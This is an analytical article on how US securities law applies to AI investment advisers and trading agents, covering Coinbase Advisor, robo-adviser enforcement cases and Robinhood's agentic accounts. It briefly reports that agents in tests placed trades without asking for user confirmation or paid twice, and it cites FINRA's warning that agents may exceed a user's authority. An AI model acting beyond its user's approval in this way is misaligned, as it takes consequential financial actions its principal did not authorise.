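The SEC then held a roundtable on 9 November 2026 on "machine-understandable data" and "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) describes the programme announced beforehand, which did not list adviser registration as a topic. One panel was to discuss how market participants use the technology, and the other its risks and costs and what the SEC should consider in order to support its use. The title of the day's speech, by the SEC's chief economist, Joshua White, was also about data (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief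 Economist Joshua White to Speak on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). Chatbots may well give better answers if financial companies publish figures in a form software can read, but that would not settle which answers require a registered adviser.

### Coinbase Advisor

Without waiting for the SEC to resolve these points, Coinbase Advisors, LLC has registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor. It is the company behind Coinbase Advisor, a chat-based tool inside the Coinbase app that recommends portfolios and trades. As DIGIT points out, the registration belongs to this separate company, and the AI model has no licence of its own.

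Coinbase launched the product on 16 June 2026, not in June 2025 as Pratt states in *The AI Adviser Paradox*. Coinbase's launch post is dated 16 June 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform* reports that the launch was on a Tuesday, which 16 June was in 2026 but not in 2025. The firm registered on 27 May 2026, according to *Coinbase Advisors*, a profile by the data vendor FINTRX, so a June 2025 launch would also mean that it advised clients almost a year before registering.

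The best description of the service is Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that advisers must give retail clients. The firm recommends digital assets, equities and derivatives but has no discretion, so clients must decide on each trade. It does not monitor their accounts, but it periodically reviews the language model's outputs to check that the recommendations remain consistent with the programme's stated investment objectives. The firm accepts in the form that it must act in the client's best interest when it acts as their adviser.

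Coinbase Advisors' fees are relevant to what counts as compensation for advice. It charges nothing for the advice but may receive a share of the revenue of affiliated companies that execute the trades, which it acknowledges gives it an incentive to encourage clients to use them. Early access was also limited to members of Coinbase One, Coinbase's subscription service. Its registration suggests that a firm can consider itself an adviser without charging directly for advice, but doesn't establish that the law required it to register.

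The form does not include the firm's legal basis for registering with the SEC instead of the states. The firm likely relies on the internet adviser exemption, because it gives advice only online and, with no accounts to manage or monitor, would have trouble reaching $100 million in assets under management.

Despite registration, Coinbase still warns users that the model's outputs "may be inaccurate or incomplete" and should not be their only source of information. The warning appears in the small print of a product page that promotes an "SEC-registered advisor you can trust" and compares it to having a professional team on call. OpenAI gives users of ChatGPT's finance feature similar warnings but disclaims the role of adviser altogether. A person who asks both tools whether to sell the same fund could get the same answer, but only Coinbase's tool is backed by a registered adviser that accepts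 a duty to act in the client's best interest.

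## What does fiduciary duty require, and what did the robo-adviser cases settle?

Under federal law, an investment adviser owes each client a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care covers the quality of the advice, and the duty of loyalty requires that the adviser not let its own interests distort that advice. The Advisers Act does not define either duty. Courts and the SEC developed them over decades, and the fullest official account is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

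The Commission itself issued the interpretation, so it carries more weight than staff guidance or an official's speech, although a court could read the Act differently. The interpretation covers automated advisers as well as human ones. In a footnote, the SEC left open how far the Act applies to impersonal advice, which the company behind an unregistered chatbot would probably claim to offer.

An adviser and a client can agree on a narrow service, such as a single retirement plan for a one-time fee, and the duty then covers only that service. They cannot waive the duty entirely. The SEC does not have to prove bad intent under section 206(2), one of the Act's anti-fraud provisions, because negligence is enough. A firm whose software misled clients therefore cannot defend itself by showing that no employee meant to mislead anyone.

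### What an automated adviser has to do

Before advising a retail client, an adviser has to ask about the person's finances, investment experience, financial sophistication and goals. For a full financial plan, the adviser has to ask about more, including debts, insurance, and marital and tax status. The adviser can generally rely on the answers and is not at fault if the client lied. An AI agent's main difficulty is knowing what to ask, and in DAPLab's tax tests even the best agents often missed key facts.

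In an ongoing relationship, the adviser also has to keep this information up to date. The SEC lists retirement, a change in marital status and a change in tax law as events that could require new questions. How often an adviser must ask depends partly on whether it is aware of such events. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job, and three months later asks it whether to buy more shares. A human adviser who knew about the job loss would have to take it into account. No known court decision addresses whether a company is "aware" of what a customer typed to its software, but a company whose product saves personal details for later answers would struggle to deny it.

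The adviser must then reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. For a risky investment, this means considering whether the client is able as well as willing to bear a loss. Most of the models that Ross and Lo tested would assess that ability poorly, because they gave so little weight to income.

An adviser also has to investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The SEC expects an adviser to weigh cost against factors such as risk, the client's time horizon and how easily the client can sell, so a deployer could not satisfy the duty just by instructing its model to always recommend the cheapest fund. If the adviser picks the broker that executes the trades, it must also seek the best overall terms for the client.

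How closely an adviser has to monitor an account depends on the service. An adviser that charges a yearly percentage of the client's assets has an extensive duty to monitor, while one that sells a single plan for a one-time fee probably has none. The adviser and client can agree on how often the adviser will check the account, as long as the client understands and consents. Coinbase Advisors relies on this when it discloses that it does not monitor clients' accounts.

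The duty to monitor is hard to apply to a chatbot subscription, because the customer pays every month and the product may have continuous access to their accounts, but it gives advice only when asked. If the parties have not agreed on a limit, the SEC looks at the length and nature of the relationship, and a monthly fee would count in favour of some duty to monitor. A deployer that does not want this duty should probably disclaim it clearly at the start.

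The duty of loyalty requires an adviser to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. The duty covers any conflict that might sway the adviser "consciously or unconsciously". It therefore applies even if the advice comes from a language model that has no motives, because the conflicting interest belongs to the firm.

Disclosure has to be specific. An adviser that already receives payments from a fund company cannot merely warn that it "may" receive them. Clients can consent by staying with the adviser, and the adviser does not have to check that each one understood. But it cannot rely on consent if it should have known the client did not understand. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the adviser has to eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained. Informed consent does not excuse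 advice that is against the client's interest.

A conflict of interest can be hard to find in a language model if it comes from training. A deployer might write an instruction to favour certain funds, as Wu and colleagues did with sponsored flights in their experiment, and anyone who read it would see the conflict, but a preference the model picked up in training leaves no such trace. Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, points out in a Law360 article (2026) that an adviser which buys a model from a supplier may discover conflicts only by testing the model's output. He also doubts that it is enough for a firm to give a standard statement that it "may use AI" when AI plays a material part in its work.

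### The staff guidance of 2017

SEC staff published their first guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. The SEC (2017) described these firms as registered advisers that use algorithms to give advice online, often with little human contact. The law firm Morgan Lewis explained at the time that the staff accepted that robo-advisers are fiduciaries and made suggestions about disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes.

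The staff wanted clients to know that an algorithm managed their account, what its assumptions and limits were, and when a human might override it. For instance, a client who expected the software to keep rebalancing would need to know that the firm might halt trading in a market panic.

Robo-advisers learned about their clients mainly from short online questionnaires. The staff suggested that firms consider whether the questions were clear and gathered enough information, and how to handle contradictory answers. If a client said they could not afford any losses and then chose an aggressive portfolio, the firm could point out the inconsistency in a pop-up message. The staff also recommended testing the code before and after release and supervising any outside company that wrote it.

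The guidance was not binding, but it had covered many of the problems the firms later had. Betterment, for example, changed its software without updating its description of the service.

### Six settled cases

The table covers four SEC enforcement cases against robo-advisers and the SEC's first two cases over false claims about AI. The provisions it lists are all in the Advisers Act or its rules.

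| Firm and year | Provisions the SEC found broken | Payment | Money for clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Anti-fraud, advertising, paid referrals, filings, records, compliance | $250,000 | None ordered |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Anti-fraud, advertising, records, compliance | $80,000 | None ordered |
| Three Schwab subsidiaries, 2022 | Anti-fraud | About $187 million | Yes |
| Betterment, 2023 | Anti-fraud, records, compliance | $9 million | Yes |
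| Delphia, 2024 | Anti-fraud, marketing, compliance | $225,000 | None ordered |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Anti-fraud, marketing, compliance | $175,000 | None ordered |

All six firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge tested the evidence or the SEC's reading of the law. The orders do not bind other firms, but they show what conduct the SEC was willing to treat as a violation, so a firm that did the same thing now would struggle to claim it had no warning.

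### Wealthfront and Hedgeable

The SEC (2018) announced its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day in December. Wealthfront, which then managed more than $11 billion, offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. The tax benefit disappears if the client buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days, which is known as a "wash sale".

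For more than three years, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it had never programmed its software to do so. At least 31% of the accounts in its tax-loss harvesting service had a wash sale. The amounts were small, at about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. Clients may well have gained overall from the service, but the SEC objected that Wealthfront had described a safeguard that did not exist.

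Wealthfront also paid bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without making the required disclosures. On Twitter, it republished praise from its own employees and investors without mentioning their financial interest. The SEC's order required Wealthfront to send every client a copy.

Hedgeable was a much smaller firm, with about $81 million under management. On its website and social media, it compared its clients' 2014 and 2015 returns with those of two competitors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), it counted only 22 client accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104 others. It did not have its competitors' results, so it estimated them from model portfolios on their websites. It also advertised its clients' return as 4.2% a year, when 4.2% was the total for both years and the annual return was 2.07%.

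The comparison would have been misleading whether a person or an algorithm had picked the investments. A company that advertised its AI adviser by showing only a few good conversations would be making the same mistake. Hedgeable's chief compliance officer had not reviewed its social media posts, not knowing that they counted as marketing.

### Schwab

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser is the clearest example of disloyalty among the six. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. But Schwab held part of each portfolio in cash, moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

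A bank can legally make money this way. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), from March 2015 to November 2018 Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, while its own analysis showed that the cash would lower their returns under most market conditions without lowering their risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that Schwab actually based the cash share on how much money it wanted to make.

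A hypothetical client with $100,000 keeps 10% of it in cash that earns 1%, while the rest earns 6%. The cash costs the client $500 a year in lost returns, the same as a 0.5% fee. Clients might not notice this cost because it never appears on a statement as a charge.

Schwab agreed to give up about $52 million in profits and interest and to pay a $135 million penalty. The SEC announced that both sums would go to harmed clients. The following year, the trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that cheques were on their way, but it gave the total as $52 million. That figure matches only the profits and interest, so it may leave out the penalty.

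The SEC's case did far more for Schwab's clients than their own lawsuit. A federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duty over the same product six days before the SEC announced its settlement (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

Schwab's algorithm worked as the company intended. A language model that steered savers towards a deployer's own cash account would raise the same issue, and the deployer would have to disclose its interest just as precisely. The main difference would be in the proof, because the SEC could point to Schwab's internal analyses of a fixed share of cash, whereas a model might steer savers towards the account in some conversations and not in others.

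### Betterment

Betterment also offered tax-loss harvesting, and its case is the most useful for thinking about faulty software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three problems.

Betterment had told clients that it scanned their accounts every day for losses to harvest. In January 2016 it began scanning each account every other day because its system could not handle the volume of trades, but it still advertised daily scans in some of its marketing until 2019. About 25,000 clients lost a total of $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, an average of about $76 each.

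The second problem affected clients who combined Betterment's own portfolio with one designed by another manager. The software skipped some sales for these clients to avoid wash sales. The restriction was sensible, but Betterment did not disclose it, and at least 3,200 accounts missed out on about $1 million.

Two coding errors also switched the service off for some clients who had turned it on. They affected only about 760 accounts, but cost at least 700 of them a total of $1.1 million, or nearly $1,600 each. One error lasted almost three years. Betterment discovered both errors only after outsiders asked questions. It then told some clients that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, although the error dated from 2016.

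The SEC traced much of this to poor communication inside the company. Engineers changed the algorithm and compliance staff reviewed what Betterment told clients, but until 2021 the company had no adequate procedure to keep the two groups in contact. A written policy on algorithms that Betterment adopted in 2017 did not fix the problem. Betterment also breached its fiduciary duty by changing its client contract without notice, in one case to disclaim liability for missed harvests.

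The $9 million penalty went into a fund for affected clients and was more than twice their estimated loss. Betterment called the problems "legacy" issues and cited an estimate that the service had saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes. If that estimate is right, the errors were small compared with the total benefit, but other customers' savings didn't help those whose accounts the software had skipped for years.

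Antonia Apps, then head of the SEC's New York office, said in the SEC (2023) announcement that robo-advisers have the same obligations as all other advisers to be open about their services and any problems that hurt clients. A firm that deploys a chatbot faces a similar problem to Betterment's whenever it switches to a new model. The new model may give different advice about the same portfolio, and the people who write the customer disclosures may not know about the change.

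### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm with an investment app, had claimed since 2019 that it used machine learning on clients' data, such as their banking and social media activity, to pick investments. It had never built this capability. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data, but it kept making similar claims until 2023.

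Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts driven by AI. The SEC found both claims false. The firm also falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, and its contract contained an improper hedge clause, a term limiting the adviser's liability.

Edwards attributes the 2024 settlements to violations of the rule that requires advisers to have adequate compliance policies. Both cases included such violations, but the SEC also relied on its anti-fraud and marketing rules, and the main misconduct was making false claims. A firm with excellent compliance policies would still have broken the law by advertising AI it did not have.

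The cases still allow a deployer to tell customers that a language model writes its recommendations, if that is true. The deployer takes a greater risk if it promises that the model "monitors" a portfolio or "learns" a client's goals, because the cases against Wealthfront and Betterment concerned similarly specific descriptions of what their software did.

### From fixed algorithms to language models

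None of the six cases decided whether an automated adviser had given a client unsuitable advice. The SEC charged the firms over what they told clients or failed to tell them, and over their records and internal controls. The cases therefore give a good deal of guidance on honesty but very little on how accurate a machine's advice has to be. That standard of accuracy matters more for language models, which can give bad advice without anyone at the company having made a false statement.

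A robo-adviser asks every client the same questions, so a regulator can read the questionnaire and judge whether it covers enough. A chatbot can ask what a client meant, which helped in the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, and it can learn things few questionnaires would cover, such as a sick parent who may soon need money. But it can also fail to ask about debts. A deployer could combine the two methods by letting the client talk freely and blocking any recommendation until the model has collected a required set of facts.

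Language models are also harder to test than fixed programs. The SEC could estimate what Betterment's clients had lost because a fixed program either scans an account on a given day or does not. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a few good test answers are weak evidence that the next one will be good. The law does not require perfection, however. Under a negligence standard, the dispute would probably be about whether the firm tested the model on realistic clients, watched for errors and corrected them.

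Edwards suggests much the same approach. He says advisers should be able to explain in plain English what a model does and why it suits the task, test it before relying on it, and keep checking its performance. When it fails, they should identify the affected clients, correct the problem and document what they did. His article is a lawyer's advice to firms and has no legal force, but a firm that did none of this would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

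Such checks depend on good records. Registered advisers already have to keep written communications about their recommendations, and Edwards argues that they should keep AI output whenever they would have to keep the same material from a human. He adds that firms may want to keep prompts and earlier drafts, especially for riskier uses. Betterment could not show investigators which clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting at certain times. A firm that kept no record of a client's conversation with its AI adviser might be unable to show what the AI asked, what the client answered or which version of the model replied.

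The biggest gap is registration. All six firms had registered as advisers, so SEC staff could inspect them, and the Betterment investigation began with an inspection. SEC staff don't routinely inspect unregistered chatbot companies. To enforce the fiduciary duty against such a company, the SEC would first have to prove that it was an adviser, which was never in dispute in the robo-adviser cases.

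### Can an algorithm be a fiduciary?

Lawyers have argued about whether software can meet a fiduciary standard since the first robo-advisers became popular. In *Robo-Advisors: A Closer Look* (2015), the lawyer Melanie Fein examined the customer agreements of leading robo-advisers and concluded that the services fell short of the standard. In April 2016, the Massachusetts securities regulator said in a policy statement that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. It objected that they did little to investigate a client's circumstances and gave only minimally personal advice. The policy applied to firms registering with the state, so it did not stop the large robo-advisers, which had registered with the SEC.

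A deeper version of this argument concerns loyalty. The SEC's interpretation quotes the legal scholar Arthur Laby, who wrote that a fiduciary has "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". A person can adopt someone else's goals and feel bound by them, but it is far from clear that a program that produces recommendations has adopted any goals. On this view, there is no real fiduciary relationship unless a human professional exercises judgment somewhere in the process.

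Megan Ji argued the opposite in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017), a note in the *Columbia Law Review*. She drew on common law and the Advisers Act to reject the idea that robo-advisers are structurally incapable of enough care. An adviser's duty depends on the service it agreed to provide, so a firm that offers simple portfolios for simple needs doesn't have to provide everything a family's private banker would. She thought regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can program its own conflicts of interest into an algorithm. The Schwab case, five years later, was a good example of this.

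The two sides disagree about the purpose of fiduciary duty. One side holds that it secures a certain kind of personal commitment, which software cannot supply. The other holds that it makes sure clients get careful advice free of undisclosed conflicts, so a firm can owe the duty and use software to perform it. US regulation follows the second view. The SEC has registered robo-advisers since at least 2008, and the internet adviser exemption is open only to firms whose software generates the advice.

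Human advisers also set a lower standard than the first view implies. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied thousands of Canadian advisers and found that many traded too often and chose expensive funds for their clients. These advisers made the same mistakes with their own money, so the problem was bad judgment more than disloyalty, and a sincere commitment to the client would not have helped.

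A language-model chatbot that discusses a client's job, family and debts is much less open to the charge that its advice is minimally personal than a questionnaire from 2016. But a firm may be unable to explain why a language model recommended one fund over another, whereas Ji was writing about algorithms whose designers could explain them. Wolk (2026), in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties*, points out that the existing standards date from a time when human judgment was behind every recommendation, and asks whether a professional who uses AI is still exercising independent judgment for the client.

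Putting a person in charge of every answer would restore that judgment but remove most of the cost advantage that makes advice affordable for people with small savings. Edwards instead recommends direct human oversight where the scale or use of AI creates meaningful risk. This seems more workable than requiring oversight always or never. Someone asking how to divide $2,000 between two index funds probably doesn't need a human reviewer, but someone about to move their entire pension might.

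### The withdrawn rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC, then chaired by Gary Gensler, voted 3–2 to propose a rule specifically for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software in their dealings with investors. Firms would have had to check each such use for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect.

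This would have been a major change for advisers, because the duty of loyalty usually allows them to keep a conflict if the client gives informed consent. Suppose an investment app's software detects that a 9 p.m. notification makes people trade more, and the firm earns money on each trade. Under the existing duty, the firm could try to explain this to its clients, though it would still have to act in their best interest. Under the proposal, it would have had to stop using the notifications to increase trading or cancel out the effect.

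Supporters thought disclosure was a poor remedy for software that adapts to each person and keeps changing. A written warning can describe a fixed commission fairly well, but it is much harder to describe how a model might use someone's habits to influence them next month. Millions of people could also receive the same kind of nudge before anyone noticed.

Opponents said the proposal was too broad. It covered any model, algorithm or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and the SEC acknowledged that some spreadsheets would qualify. Industry groups warned that firms would have to review thousands of ordinary tools and might drop useful ones to avoid the expense. They also thought the rule was unnecessary because advisers already had a fiduciary duty and brokers had a best-interest rule. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who voted against the proposal,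 criticised its move away from disclosure.

The SEC's legal authority was also in doubt. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down SEC rules for private fund advisers that relied on some of the same statutory powers. The SEC had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed. On 12 June 2025, under Paul Atkins, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other unfinished proposals and said it would publish a new proposal if it decided to act on any of these subjects.

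The objection to the proposal's breadth was strong, because a rule about AI has little need to cover spreadsheets. The argument that existing duties were enough is more persuasive for advisers than for the market as a whole. An adviser already has to eliminate or reduce any conflict that it cannot explain well enough for a retail client to consent, but that duty does not cover companies outside the definition of an adviser. The proposal would have covered only brokers and advisers that were registered or required to register, so a chatbot company in neither group could have tuned its product to encourage trading without breaking the new rule.

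## Who answers for trades when a broker admits outside AI agents?

Without the withdrawn rule, a broker that accepts orders from an AI agent has only its older duties, most of which concern how it handles orders and runs its business. It generally doesn't have to consider whether a trade suits the customer unless it recommended the trade. When the agent comes from another company, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation.

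The brokerage app Robinhood is the main test of that argument. It has let customers connect outside agents since 27 May 2026, and it announced its own agents in September.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood (2026) said in its launch announcement that a customer opens a separate "agentic" account, puts money into it and connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. The agent can trade only with the money in that account. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect the agent at any time.

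The separation applies only to trading. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, holdings and past orders. This could improve the agent's choices, since one that sees a retirement account full of technology shares has a reason not to buy more of them. But the data then goes to the AI provider, under that provider's terms.

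A notification arrives after the trade, so only an approval step can stop a bad one. At launch, that step seems to have depended largely on the agent. Robinhood said agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and a customer could tell the agent to trade without asking. The early list of functions in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* had separate functions for simulating and placing an order, so an agent could presumably place an order without simulating it first. Coinbase's tests, in which Claude asked for confirmation and ChatGPT did not, suggest there was a real risk of agents skipping the approval step.

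Robinhood's own agents have a firmer safeguard. Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that customers would be able to create an agent inside the app, and that approval of each trade would be on by default, though customers can turn it off. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Someone who uses Loops to trade overnight will have a strong reason to turn approvals off.

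In May, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought, but by late July they could also trade options and cryptocurrency. An agent that buys shares with the cash in the account can lose no more than the customer put in. Some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, as Robinhood warns, so the separate account would protect the customer less if the agent could use those strategies.

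### How many people use them

Published counts of agentic accounts range from 70,000 to 150,000. They come from different dates and are consistent with steady growth:

| Date in 2026 | Accounts or customers | Money in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 | Not given |
| 29 July | Nearly 100,000 | Over $100 million |
| 29 September | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| 27 October | Not given | Over $250 million |

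The Information reported the first figure. The second row comes from Robinhood's second-quarter results (2026), and the third from its September announcement. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, gave the last figure on an earnings call, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript.

These figures imply an average of very roughly $1,700 per customer. About one in 190 of Robinhood's 28.4 million funded customers had opened an agentic account by September. Robinhood also says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, but that count includes price and balance lookups. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others compared different agents to see which did better.

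### What the customer agrees to

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer "assume[s] all risk" for the agent's orders, and must watch the account and make sure the agent works as intended. Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, does not guarantee that their output is accurate or suitable, and is not responsible for losses from their decisions.

That is hard to reconcile with another part of the launch announcement, where Robinhood said that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. A company can keep such records without supervising anyone, but a customer in a dispute would surely ask what Robinhood knew and when.

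Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the customer is responsible even for civil, regulatory or criminal violations by the AI. Robinhood may have meant that, but a private contract cannot decide who broke the law. It can only divide losses between the parties, and brokers face limits on doing even that.

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court read the section as protecting the Act's substantive obligations. A customer therefore cannot waive a broker's duty to supervise its business or to seek the best reasonably available terms for an order.

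The clause still protects the broker where it had no duty to the customer. If an outside agent follows its instructions and buys a share that then falls by half, Robinhood has not broken any obvious rule, with or without the clause. Robinhood is a member of SIPC, the fund that protects customers when a broker fails, but SIPC replaces missing assets and does not cover bad trades.

### Supervision and market access

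FINRA requires a broker to supervise its staff and its business. The duty does not normally extend to a customer's own adviser, relative or software, so Robinhood may well be right that it need not supervise an outside agent's reasoning. Robinhood must still supervise its own part, including how it opens accounts, approves customers for options, handles orders and monitors for market manipulation.

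FINRA has already enforced this duty against Robinhood for its use of software. In June 2021 it fined the company $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. Robinhood agreed to both without admitting or denying the findings. Among other failures, FINRA found that Robinhood had relied on "option account approval bots" with little human oversight and had approved customers who did not qualify for options trading. Robinhood was responsible for these checks even though the customers directed their own trading.

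The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers whose connections carry orders to an exchange or similar trading system, whether a person or a program wrote the order. These brokers need automatic controls that block orders above preset credit limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks. Robinhood sends many orders to trading firms instead of exchanges, so for some orders the duty may fall on the firm that receives them.

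The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital. A year earlier, Knight's faulty software had sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Similar controls could catch an agent that submits the same order repeatedly, which is a plausible failure because paying twice was the most common error in the Agent Money Benchmark. They would not catch an agent that puts a nervous saver's whole balance into one volatile share, because the order itself would look normal.

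### Regulation Best Interest and the outside agent

Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, a broker that recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis for thinking that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and must not put its own interest first. The rule does not apply if the broker recommends nothing.

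Robinhood classes its agentic accounts as "self-directed", meaning the customer makes the decisions. But a broker that recommends a share to someone with a self-directed account still has to comply with the rule. The SEC has no fixed definition of a recommendation, so it looks at the facts of each case, especially whether a customer could reasonably take a communication as a call to action and how closely the broker tailored it to that person.

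Two of Robinhood's sample instructions differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. One is to buy $100 of a fictional stock, ROAR, every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer has picked the stock, the amount and the trigger, so the agent only carries out a standing order. The other is to build a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain. In that case the agent picks the shares, and Robinhood's statement that "all investment decisions are yours" is much less convincing.

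Even so, the second portfolio is probably not Robinhood's recommendation if the customer brought in an outside agent. Regulation Best Interest covers brokers and the people who work for them, not independent AI companies. Someone who asks Claude to choose shares and buys them through Robinhood is in much the same position as someone who follows a newsletter's picks.

Robinhood could weaken this defence by getting more involved. FINRA holds a broker responsible for another company's content if the broker helped prepare it or endorsed it, and a regulator might apply the same reasoning to an outside agent the broker helped design. A message urging a particular customer to open an agentic account could also count as recommending a type of account, though a general advertisement probably would not.

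The rule matters here partly because Robinhood has a financial interest in how often agents trade. It charges no commission on shares and instead receives payments from the trading firms and exchanges it sends orders to. The Information points out that Robinhood might earn less per trade from agents than from people, if agents react to news faster and are harder for trading firms to profit from, but that agents could still raise its revenue by adding to the total number of trades. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must address this conflict of interest if it recommends frequent trading, but not if it only receives the orders.

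### A friend with trading authority

Brokers have long taken orders from people other than the account holder. A customer can sign a limited power of attorney that lets a friend trade in the account but not withdraw money. The friend's authorised orders bind the customer, and the broker ordinarily has no duty to judge whether they are wise. Robinhood treats outside agents similarly. The law already lets people entrust their savings to a friend who may trade badly, so it is not obvious why it should stop them from letting a language model trade with $1,700.

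The main difference between a friend and an AI agent is whom the customer can sue when one of them trades wrongly. A friend with trading authority is a legal agent, so the customer can sue the friend for ignoring instructions or trading for personal gain. The law generally treats an AI agent's trades as the customer's own, so the customer would have to find a claim against the company that supplied the software, which has probably disclaimed responsibility too.

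A popular model could also make the same bad trade in thousands of accounts on the same morning, whereas friends make different mistakes from one another. Robinhood built the connection for outside agents, publishes sample instructions and advertises the result. That does not turn every trade into a recommendation, but it is a good reason to expect stronger controls from Robinhood than from a broker that has only accepted a customer's power of attorney for a friend.

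### The broker's own agent

Responsibility for trades probably changes when the agent belongs to the broker. Robinhood Agents are more like someone who works for Robinhood, because the company supplies the tools, the memory and the app, although an outside lab supplies the language model.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the agent before its release, contains one possible defence. It states that the outside language model generates the output, that this output is not Robinhood's recommendation, and that the tester directs the strategy and is responsible for the trades. The public terms may differ, but Robinhood also disclaims advice and recommendations in its customer disclosure for Cortex Assistant, an AI feature that its registered broker provides for securities.

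This defence looks weak. A broker that bought stock picks from another firm and suggested them to individual customers would still be recommending those stocks. In 2001 guidance on online tools, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, treated a list of specific securities to buy or sell as a recommendation if a broker's tool produced it from a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance. It did not treat search results as a recommendation if the tool only found securities matching the customer's own broad criteria. An agent that reads someone's portfolio and proposes a trade for approval is much closer to the first tool.

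The rule might still apply to Robinhood if the customer switched approvals off. FINRA has long treated trades that a broker makes at its own discretion as recommended, even if nobody mentions them to the customer first. Its rule on discretionary accounts also requires the customer to give written authority to "a stated individual or individuals", and it is hard to count a language model as an individual. Robinhood would reply that the customer holds the discretion and exercises it by setting the strategy. That argument is persuasive for the ROAR instruction but not for an open-ended request to find good investments. If Robinhood has broad discretion, it may also need to be a registered adviser.

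Robinhood already sells automated portfolio management through a separate registered adviser. The service, Robinhood Strategies, had over 300,000 customers in July. A customer who wants Robinhood to choose investments can use that service, which carries a fiduciary duty, or get something similar from an agent whose small print disclaims responsibility for its decisions. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* promotes its own agents alongside outside ones, but the small print still describes a "third-party AI agent" that Robinhood does not control or supervise. That description fits a chatbot the customer connects from outside much better than one Robinhood built into its app.

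Massachusetts imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers that give advice, and in 2020 its securities regulator accused Robinhood of breaching that duty by using lists of popular stocks and game-like features to encourage trading. The state's highest court upheld the fiduciary rule in 2023, but Robinhood settled for $7.5 million in January 2024, before any court had decided whether those design features amounted to recommendations.

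### What FINRA and the SEC have said

FINRA discussed AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the user's authority or take steps that nobody could later reconstruct. It encouraged firms to track what agents do, limit their behaviour and decide where a person should be involved.

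Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, later described what brokers had told FINRA staff about their agents. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six types, one of which analyses markets and executes trades. Neither publication creates new rules. In both, FINRA maintains that its existing rules are technology-neutral and still apply when brokers use AI.

That position is sensible for an agent the broker runs, and it supports applying Regulation Best Interest to Robinhood's own agents. It is much less useful for outside agents, because FINRA was writing about AI that brokers use in their businesses, whereas the customer uses an outside agent.

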